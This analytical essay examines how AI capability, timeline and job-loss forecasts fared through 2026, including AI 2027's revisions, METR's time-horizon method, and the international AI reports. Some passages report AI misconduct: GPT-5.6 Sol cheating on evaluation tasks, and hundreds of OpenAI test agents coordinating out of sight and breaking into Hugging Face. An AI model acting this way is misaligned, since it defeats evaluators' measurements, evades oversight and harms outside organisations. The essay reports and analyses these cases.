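The new dates deserve some caution. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which gave a date between February 2027 and mid-2028, but nearly all the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For the February date, they took their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which were fewer than 4% of the total. Such a low share most likely means that something is wrong with the model, which makes the remaining futures a poor basis for predicting what comes next. Lifland and colleagues said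 that they had published quickly and might have made errors, but they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, which a company co-founder said could have helped competitors. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points. METR takes no payment for its work, but it depends on the companies for access.

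Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* presents contrary evidence from OpenAI and Google, based on data about how their own staff use AI. Naam, a technology writer, argues that AI does far worse on messy real work than on tests. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than the scenario had projected. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so both findings could be correct. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. He thinks progress is fast enough to be alarming, but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

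### A disputed curve in the timeline model

The most detailed technical criticism came in 2025 from a pseudonymous writer, titotal, who worked through the timeline model behind the scenario. The model extrapolates the length of task that AI can complete, and one version assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, then n doublings take

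5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

The total time stays below 50 months however many doublings there are. In this version of the model, AI therefore becomes able to complete tasks of any length within about four years, and the starting task length hardly matters. If every doubling took 5 months, there would be only ten in the same period, which would multiply task length by about a thousand.

AI 2027 argues for a curve of this kind. A system as capable as a person would not fail at a task merely because it was long, so at some point the measured task length has to rise faster than any steady doubling. That supports acceleration at some stage, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

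In their reply, the authors apologised for sharing a graph that did not show a typical run of their model, dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, and agreed that their forecast for one test was inconsistent with the rest. They kept the curve itself. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues still listed the disagreement over it among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from task length, and added that it was unclear whether any finite task length would correspond to full automation.

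### How the authors graded themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, compares the scenario with what happened in 2025. For each quantitative prediction, it estimates how fast events moved relative to the scenario. For example, a development that took twelve months instead of the scenario's six would score 0.5. Averaging the scores within each category, such as computing power or company finances, and then averaging the categories gave about 65% of the scenario's pace.

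Applying that figure to the rest of the story gives new dates. The scenario's takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, runs from about January to December 2027, or from 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace it would start and end

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months

after publication, in December 2027 and May 2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

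The result depends a good deal on how the authors averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and averaging all 15 directly would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. At 84%, the takeoff would end in June 2028, eleven months earlier than at 65%. They averaged by category so that computing power would not dominate, which seems reasonable and produced a lower score.

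The result also depends on which prediction is used for comparison. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace in the graph the authors had shared by mistake, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model. The authors can fairly say that their model did well on this measure, though someone who had seen only the graph could just as fairly say that their prediction was too high.

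The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. One of the authors explained in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was so low mostly because they had changed their starting point. After a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, they decided that their original estimate for early 2025 had been too high. They also acknowledged, in a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, that they wished they had better data.

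The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, and this is the weakest part of their self-assessment. They passed a prediction that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs because they considered its "spirit" correct, although they doubted that many people used agents that way. They also noted that one passage was already true when they published it. An independent grader might well have agreed, but people marking their own work have a reason to be generous. To their credit, they published every score and resolution in a spreadsheet, so critics can recalculate the result.

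Forecasters in a wider survey expected AI to score 88% on a standard coding test by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81%. They also expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. *AI 2027* also overestimated the coding score and underestimated revenue, though its revenue forecast was much closer, at $18 billion for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive forecasts for tests like the coding one.

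In July 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate of the pace to about 75%, with a range of 70 to 90%. These figures cover progress over the whole period since publication, whereas METR's November estimate was of the current speed at one company. A project that had been behind on average could therefore still be ahead on acceleration.

### "Officially postponed"

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out. After Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, Marcus claimed vindication in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He argued that the US government had built its AI policy on a fantasy and that such stories helped AI companies raise money. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior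 White House policy adviser, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

Some of this criticism was fair. Officials who had planned around the most likely year as if it were a fixed date had reason to feel misled, even if the mistake was their own. But Marcus also wrote that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". That term ends in January 2029, and he gave no probability, so he had replaced one dated prediction with another. If the AI Futures Project's current forecast is right, he has a good chance of being wrong, depending on how he defines AGI.

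In January 2026 the Guardian ran the story under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and many outlets abroad repeated it. Qubit's Hungarian headline, *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), means "AI is not developing fast enough, the end of the world has to be postponed". Bug's Croatian headline, *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, says Kokotajlo had predicted that AI would destroy humanity by 2027. In the scenario, that happens in 2030, and only in one of the endings. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* gives the correct date, but the Romanian outlet Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* moves it to the mid-2030s. These errors are small, but they spread much as the glacier date did, with one outlet rewriting another.

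Antena 3 also carried the Guardian's interview with Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report. He said that many other people had pushed back their timelines over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. He described opinion accurately, but within three months the authors he was commenting on had begun to shorten their timelines.

In a post of 27 January, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected to the coverage and listed articles in the Guardian, the Independent and Inc. as containing substantial errors. It complained, among other things, that journalists implied the authors had been confident about 2027, and stressed that they "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year". They were right about what they had written, but naming the project after a year was likely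 to make people think it predicted that year.

The April revision, which moved the dates earlier again, seems to have attracted almost no attention from large outlets. One of the few reports was Smith's *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, an article on a small news site that labels it AI-generated. Outlets including Mother Jones did mention the November revision, but as part of a larger story about METR's findings and growing alarm among safety researchers. A postponed doomsday is easier to joke about than an 18-month shift in a median, and critics of the scenario had no reason to publicise a revision that weakened their case.

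The authors' reputation survived the mockery fairly well. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Some people may still have lost trust in the authors, but the invitation shows that a much-publicised change of date had not shut Kokotajlo out of policy discussions.

### Dates for different kinds of general AI

Other published forecasts for general AI differ by more than two decades. In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first general one, both later than in August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median for AGI was 2050. A group of superforecasters gave 2047.

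| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics test, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Same as for Kokotajlo | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes harder tests of conversation, knowledge and coding, and can direct a robot to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
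| Expert panel, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The two Metaculus forecasts come from roughly the same crowd, so most of the four-year gap between them must come from their definitions. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition and differed by two years, so they disagree about progress. The panel's much later date presumably reflects differences in both definition and opinion, since its members are different people considering a far more demanding event. AI lagging in a single occupation would be enough to delay it.

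Even 2050 makes the panel sound more confident than it was. The experts' median probability that the event would happen before 2100 was 80%, and the 2050 date assumes that it does. Someone who held both median views would think the chance of AGI by 2050 was only about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

Her unconditional median would therefore be later than 2050. However, the institute has warned that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

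Definitions may also help explain why the Metaculus dates moved later over a year when the AI Futures Project's dates for coding ended up earlier. Better coding does little to help a system assemble a model car. AI companies also have little reason to run some of the tests in the weakly general definition, so the forecast date could pass unmet because nobody had tried them.

### If an assessment had adopted one of these dates

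Suppose an official assessment published in mid-2025 had told governments to expect superintelligence in 2027. The January 2026 headlines about a delayed apocalypse would have named the body that published it, which would then have had to explain why it had relied on a date earlier than its source's own median estimate. By November the same source would have been defending 2027 again. The assessors could have said that they had been nearly right all along, but few people who saw the January headlines would have been likely to notice.

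The second International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, when the AI Futures Project's forecast dates were furthest in the future. If the report had adopted those dates, governments would have read that AI would probably take over coding in late 2029 or early 2032. The forecasters withdrew both dates within two months, and by November they expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. An official who had scheduled new safety rules for 2030 on that basis could justifiably have accused the report of complacency.

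The panel's forecast of 2050 would have been much safer for the assessors' reputation, because for years hardly anyone could have shown it to be wrong. But it might have been worse for governments. AI could automate most AI research in 2028 and still fail to match nine in ten professionals in at least one occupation. The forecast could then prove correct even though ministers who had taken it to mean "not for a generation" were badly unprepared.

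Small groups can also revise forecasts much faster than official bodies. The AI Futures Project published four sets of forecasts between the end of December 2025 and mid-November 2026, whereas the UN panel's main report comes out once a year. Any date copied into an annual report would probably be superseded before the next edition.

An assessment can just as easily omit the condition attached to a date. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for the industry to do that in September. If the companies do slow down and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters can reply that their condition failed, but an assessment that printed only the year will have been wrong.

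## Capability forecasts in the international reports of 2026

Neither of the international assessments published in 2026 names a year for general AI, so neither is tied to a date as *AI 2027* is by its title, but both make claims about future capability. In February, Bengio and colleagues presented four scenarios for 2030, an extrapolated trend and several numerical forecasts. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI extrapolated the same trend and outlined what it expects in the short, medium and long term. The trend comes from METR's time horizon, a measurement that became less reliable during 2026 because AI was becoming too capable for the tests. Most of the claims that can already be checked have turned out too low.

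### Progress to 2030

Bengio and colleagues write that experts have reached little consensus on how AI will progress to 2030. The OECD's scenarios show the range.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Structured reasoning and computer work as a useful assistant, with little ability to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
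| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month, under high-level human direction | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work as well as people or better, though physical tasks mostly lag behind | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities. Individual scenarios can prove wrong, though the set as a whole hardly can. When the report came out, AI could already complete some tasks that take people hours, so the first scenario implies hardly any progress in four years. A couple more years of ordinary progress would rule it out.

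The report's main conditional forecast is more specific. If AI keeps improving at its "current rate", by 2030 it will complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days. Bengio and colleagues start from tasks of about 30 minutes, which AI completed 80% of the time in 2025, and assume that this length doubles every seven months. The 48 months to the start of 2030 allow 48 ÷ 7 ≈ 6.9 doublings, so the length would reach

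0.5 × 2^6.9 ≈ 60 hours,

or between seven and eight working days.

But the seven-month doubling time is an average over six years, and recent progress had been faster. A chart in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's report shows METR's time horizons doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024, more than a year before the February report's evidence ended. The chart covers tasks that AI completes half the time. If the time horizon for 80% success grew equally fast, AI would be completing tasks of about 700 hours, or more than four months of work, by the start of 2030. "Current rate" could therefore mean either rate, and Bengio and colleagues used the slower one.

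The same chapter contains two other numerical inconsistencies. In a summary box, the computing power used to train the largest models grows 125-fold by 2030, but in the main text it grows roughly 3,000-fold. Both figures presumably come from fivefold annual growth, over three years in the box (5³ = 125) and five in the text (5⁵ = 3,125). The chapter also estimates that better algorithms could cut the computing power needed for a given capability by 10 to 100 times by 2030 if they keep improving at the upper end of current estimates. That upper end is sixfold a year, which would give a cut of about 1,300 times over four years (6⁴ ≈ 1,300). Neither error affects the report's conclusions, but both are the kind of mistake that made the glacier passage so easy to ridicule, and a reviewer could have caught them with simple arithmetic.

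The UN panel's short-, medium- and long-term trajectories contain no numbers, and the panel does not say how many years each term covers. For the short term, it expects larger models, "mainstream adoption of reasoning models" and early agents doing real-world tasks. For the medium term, it expects networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, and mature tools for understanding what happens inside a model. For the long term, it expects self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration of the technology".

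Some of this had already happened. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had described reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, as mainstream. The panel also reports that AI capabilities are "potentially accelerating" and that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Events could contradict only the order of steps in the trajectories, in which governments establish rules and researchers develop mature ways of inspecting models before AI begins to improve itself. METR's November finding that AI had greatly sped up work at Anthropic suggests that this order may be too optimistic.

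### How METR measures time horizons

METR's test suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, that take skilled people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR times people on a task where it can, and otherwise a researcher estimates how long the task would take. An AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how these marks become a single number. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

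chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. A task with t equal to h gives a chance of 1 ÷ 2, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a horizon of 12 hours and β of 0.6, for example, it would be

12 × 0.25^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours.

A model that succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take a day and a half may succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take just over an hour.

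A time horizon measures the amount of human work in a task, which an AI may take much more or much less time to complete. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), stresses that it is not how long an AI can work independently, but many people misread it that way. Bengio and colleagues make this mistake in their chapter on loss of control, where they describe the seven-month doubling as growth in the time over which "agents can autonomously operate". In their list of key developments, they also say that AI agents can "reliably" complete some half-hour tasks, although the underlying success rate is 80%. They are more careful in the body of the report, where they note that 80% is probably too low for many professional uses.

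On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat and raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent values by as much as 20%. The correction matters little for the trend, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one to two and a half months of progress at the rates the UN panel cites.

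Other choices affect the measured horizon more. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, which a developer could have trained on, reduces this to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is good at that type of task. Better results can also lower the horizon. If METR counts Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon falls from 12 hours to nine, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

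The long tasks are the weakest part of the suite. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. Its researchers estimated the times for the rest, and about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. No task takes longer than 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, few remain to show where its success rate would drop to half, so the estimate depends on the fitted curve. For this reason, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the present tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated.

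Critics on LessWrong had made similar complaints about shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range of one to four hours, where leading models stood in 2025, and that their topics were public. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* accepts that the trend is visible over several years, but objects that the margins of error for GPT-4 and the clearly better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially. This criticism weakens claims about the last few months more than the claim that AI has improved exponentially since 2019, but an annual report is most likely to be quoted on the last few months.

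### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unreliable time-horizon measurements can be. METR (2026) detected cheating, defined as breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it, at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same setup. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

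| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts removes much of the evidence from the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. That is why the interval for the middle figure runs from under two working days to more than five working years. R&D World reports that METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

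The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, a gap of 4.6 doublings. That is a year and a half of progress if the figure doubles every four months, or more than two and a half years if it doubles every seven. Assessors who printed only the lowest figure would have placed Sol slightly behind a model from February, while assessors who printed only the highest would have told governments that AI could do seven weeks of skilled work. Both could have cited METR. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) shows that a short news article can explain the difference clearly enough.

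### How soon "soon" is

The UN panel set no deadline for its forecast that agents will "soon" do work that takes programmers days or weeks, but its doubling times of four to seven months imply one. In METR's January figures, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.33 hours. Two years later the horizon would be

5.33 × 2^(24/7) ≈ 57 hours with a seven-month doubling, and
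5.33 × 2^(24/4) ≈ 341 hours with a four-month doubling.

The first is about seven working days and the second more than eight working weeks, so "days or weeks" is a fair description of where the trend leads by late 2027. The same calculation gives a date for each length of task:

| Task length in human working time | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Two days (16 hours) | May 2026 | October 2026 |
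| One week (40 hours) | November 2026 | July 2027 |
| One month (160 hours) | July 2027 | September 2028 |

The two rates predict dates only five months apart for AI doing two-day tasks, but more than a year apart for month-long ones. A government can't tell from "four to seven months" whether AI will do month-long projects before its next budget or after its next election.

The starting point is uncertain too. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, and starting from there would bring every date in the table forward by five to eight months. If the March correction took the full 20% off the 320 minutes, the two-year figures would fall to about 46 and 273 hours. Requiring more reliable work makes a bigger difference. Starting from the 30 minutes that AI could manage with 80% success, two years of growth gives only about five hours at the slower rate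 and 32 at the faster one. The panel does not mention a success rate, so a critic and a defender could disagree about whether the same AI system in 2027 had fulfilled the forecast.

As far as anyone can tell, the forecast has held up so far. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, about when the faster rate implied it would reach that level. But METR's measurements stop being reliable at that length. The panel's forecast concerns tasks that take days or weeks, and no one currently has enough tasks of that length to test it.

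Comparing two recent models does not settle the rate of progress either. Opus 4.6 came out a little over ten weeks after Opus 4.5. If its horizon was 12 hours, the doubling time between them was about two months. If its horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, the figure from the private tasks, the doubling time was between five and six months. The comparison is rough because the figure for the earlier model predates METR's correction, but it shows why one new model is not enough evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down.

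### Forecasts that AI overtook

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems, written by mathematicians, that range from Olympiad level to research questions that could take a specialist days. When it came out in 2024, the best AI systems solved under 2% of the problems. By the time of their February report, GPT-5 solved about 25%.

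In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a best score of 88%, on a chart that ends in spring 2026. AI had passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 about four years early and within months of the report's publication. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, since Bengio and colleagues refer to "undergraduate-level" problems, whereas the panel's chart covers the first three of the test's levels, including research questions. If anything, this difference makes the forecast look worse, because the panel's set is harder.

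Results should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's median half the time, so exceeding it is not in itself a sign of bad forecasting. Exceeding the 2030 median in 2026 is much more surprising. How surprising depends on the chance the experts gave to a score near 90% in 2026, but the report prints only the medians. If it had also printed ranges, assessors could have shown whether the score was just inside what the experts thought possible or far outside it.

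The panel also cites the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In July 2025 AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score, which the panel says came "significantly earlier than many experts had predicted". The panel names no experts and gives none of their dates, so readers can't tell whether the prediction was off by one year or ten. The omission is odd, because the size of the error would have been the panel's best evidence for its warning to governments about the pace of AI.

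Other forecasts of AI progress were also too low. Specialists expected AI to take at least five years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and METR's staff did not foresee the acceleration they found at Anthropic. Exceptions include the coding test on which forecasters had expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than AI achieved. Tests on which AI improves quickly also attract more attention than those on which it improves slowly, so a list of famous misses will exaggerate how often forecasts are too low.

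Bengio and colleagues describe another reason not to read too much into test scores, an "evaluation gap" in which AI does better on tests than in practice. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote code that worked but needed a good deal of human effort before it could be used in a real project. Forecasters could therefore underestimate progress on FrontierMath by years and still be right about how soon AI will change most people's work.

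Another of the report's forecasts bears more directly on risk. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold within a few years, so that as much progress as occurred from 2018 to 2024 would take only two years. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was about twofold, with threefold still possible. One company's internal pace does not resolve the question, but someone who had held the 8% view would have good reason to raise that estimate.

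### Evidence from before December 2025

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. A report needs a cut-off, because over 100 experts cannot check and review a text that changes every week, and theirs was only about two months before publication. It still left the report looking dated within half a year. Some of the same quantities appear in the UN panel's report, which allows a comparison:

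| | February report | UN panel, July |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | About 25% | 88% |
| Best score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test | Over 80% | About 95% |
| People using AI every week | At least 700 million | Over a billion |
| Doubling time for task length | Seven months | Four to seven months |

The figures for task length went out of date fastest. The report published in February gave "just over two hours" as the length of task on which the best systems succeeded half the time. That figure was already low at the report's evidence cutoff, by which time METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 was public before the report came out. By March the highest estimate was about 12 hours.

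Computer security changed even more. The February report's summary mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw in April that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test that requires AI to reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Nothing in the February report ruled this out, but an official who used it in May to judge what attackers could do would have underestimated them.

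These figures were all correct when written, but the report uses the word "current" throughout, and readers will take it to mean the day they are reading. Both reports cite a test in which AI agents beat human researchers on two-hour AI research tasks but did worse on eight-hour ones. The panel adds that capabilities have improved since, so the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". From this, readers can tell in which direction the figure is likely to go out of date.

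### "Current systems lack the capabilities"

The sentence most exposed to this problem is the February judgment that current systems "lack the capabilities" for loss of control, where nobody has a clear path to regaining it. In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues add only that systems are improving in relevant areas. According to the full chapter, a system would need several abilities at once, including planning over long periods, deceiving people, evading oversight and copying itself to other computers. In laboratories, researchers had seen rudimentary forms of these abilities, but the systems usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Combining the abilities over a long time in the real world was "beyond current systems".

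Five months later, between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

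The February sentence still holds under its own definition, because OpenAI contained the agents once it had identified them, and there is no sign that the agents could have kept running after people set out to stop them. The sentence was also about the systems of late 2025, and OpenAI was testing newer ones. It is harder to defend under the broader definition in the UN panel's September brief, because for about a week people at OpenAI did not know the behaviour was theirs to stop and so could not steer or halt it.

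The incident does more damage to the reasoning behind the sentence. Bengio and colleagues had based their argument partly on the fact that worrying behaviour appeared only in laboratories and that people usually detected it. These agents were in a test, but they broke into a company that was not part of it, and OpenAI discovered the attack more than a week after it began. They also combined planning, coordination and evasion of oversight on a scale that the February report gave readers no reason to expect. An assessor who still believes that current systems can't cause a lasting loss of control needs a new argument, based on what it would take for agents to resist a determined effort to shut them down.

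The report also said that AI models had become more likely to find loopholes in evaluations, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. If METR is right about the agents' goal, the attack was an extreme case of that behaviour. The warning appears in the same paragraph of the summary as the reassurance, but a critic looking for a mistake will quote only the reassurance, and few people who hear it will check the definition.

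The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI instead stated that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", that nobody can guarantee agents will follow instructions, and that there was growing evidence of cases in which they had not. The Hugging Face incident supports all three claims. They were safer because a year without incidents would not have contradicted them, but they tell a minister less about how dangerous present systems are. The February report answered that question directly, which was riskier. Its answer may well have been correct, but it had to last until the next annual edition, and after July anyone defending it had to begin by explaining what "loss of control" meant.

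## Forecasts of job losses from AI

Forecasts about jobs raise similar disputes over definitions, because AI can become able to do a job without putting anyone out of work. Two forecasts from the 2010s are old enough to show how this happens. One was an estimate that 47% of American employment was at high risk, and the other was Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. Dario Amodei's 2025 warning of 10 to 20% unemployment covers the period up to 2030.

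### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey (economics) and Michael Osborne (machine learning), estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. Its main source was O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes what people do in each occupation.

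Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations about which they felt confident. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. They then took nine ratings from the database for qualities that made work hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. An algorithm learned how the ratings related to the labels and gave each of 702 occupations a score, f, which converts into a probability:

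probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f)).

A score of zero means 50%, and higher scores mean that automation is more likely. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70%. The 702 occupations employed 138.4 million people, so the high-risk ones employed about

0.47 × 138.4 million ≈ 65 million.

The calculation counts every worker in occupations with a probability of automation above 70% and none in occupations below that, so it does not estimate how many jobs computers would take over, even in theory. If ten occupations of equal size each had a probability of 48%, the high-risk share would be zero, although on average nearly five of the ten would be automatable.

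### What happened to the time frame

The 2013 paper gave a loose time frame. As quoted in Business Insider's *Here's The Percentage Odds That Your Job Gets Replaced By A Robot*, it described the high-risk occupations as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which means between 2023 and 2033. Elsewhere in the paper, Frey and Osborne predicted that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated".

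Five years later, in *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and that they had provided no timeline. They quoted the paper's reference to an "unspecified number of years", but not the later passage that suggests a decade or two. They were right that they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, but they had given a period of years, and readers reasonably remembered it.

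Other people dropped the time period or made it more definite. *Robot-proof* (2019), from Frey and Osborne's own Oxford Martin School, called the result a "startling prediction" that nearly half of US jobs were at risk, without saying by when. The American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* says that Frey and Osborne "projected job losses". The emptywheel blog post *The Future of Work Part 4* (2017) raised the figure to 49% and shortened the period to "10 or so years". Business Insider kept the period but misreported 47% of employment as 47% of the 702 occupations. The two differ because some occupations employ millions of people and others a few thousand.

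The attention benefited the university. In a submission to REF 2021, the British exercise that grades university research, Oxford credited the paper with rekindling a worldwide debate that "transformed public and policy considerations of the future of work". The paper would probably have had less influence if its result had been presented as the share of jobs, 47%, in occupations above its cut-off.

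### A lower estimate from the same 70 labels

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) objected that the method assumes machines take over whole occupations, when even high-risk occupations often include many tasks that are hard to automate. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* they allowed for differences between people in the same occupation and estimated that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The OECD's own estimate in 2018 was 14%, with another 32% of jobs at a risk of 50 to 70%.

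Osborne and Frey replied that the work of taxi drivers or cashiers hardly varies from one employer to the next. They also argued that companies simplify tasks to suit a new machine, much as farms with different soils all adopted tractors. They found it odd that Arntz and colleagues had included the worker's sex, education and income among the inputs. By that method, a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven one for decades.

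These are good objections, although Osborne and Frey offered little evidence that tasks within occupations vary as little as they assumed. The 70% cut-off also explains part of the gap. According to Osborne and Frey, the median job in the OECD's study had a 48% chance of being automatable. A model that places many jobs near the middle will put a low share above 70%, while one that places most jobs near 0 or 100% can put a high share there, even if both predict about the same amount of automation overall.

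All three estimates also rest on the same 70 labels, since neither of the later studies collected new judgments about what computers could do. An assessment that reported "between 9% and 47%" would give the impression that independent studies had shown the true figure to lie in that range. If the Oxford researchers' 2013 judgments were wrong, all three estimates would be affected by the error.

### Too high on jobs, too low on some abilities

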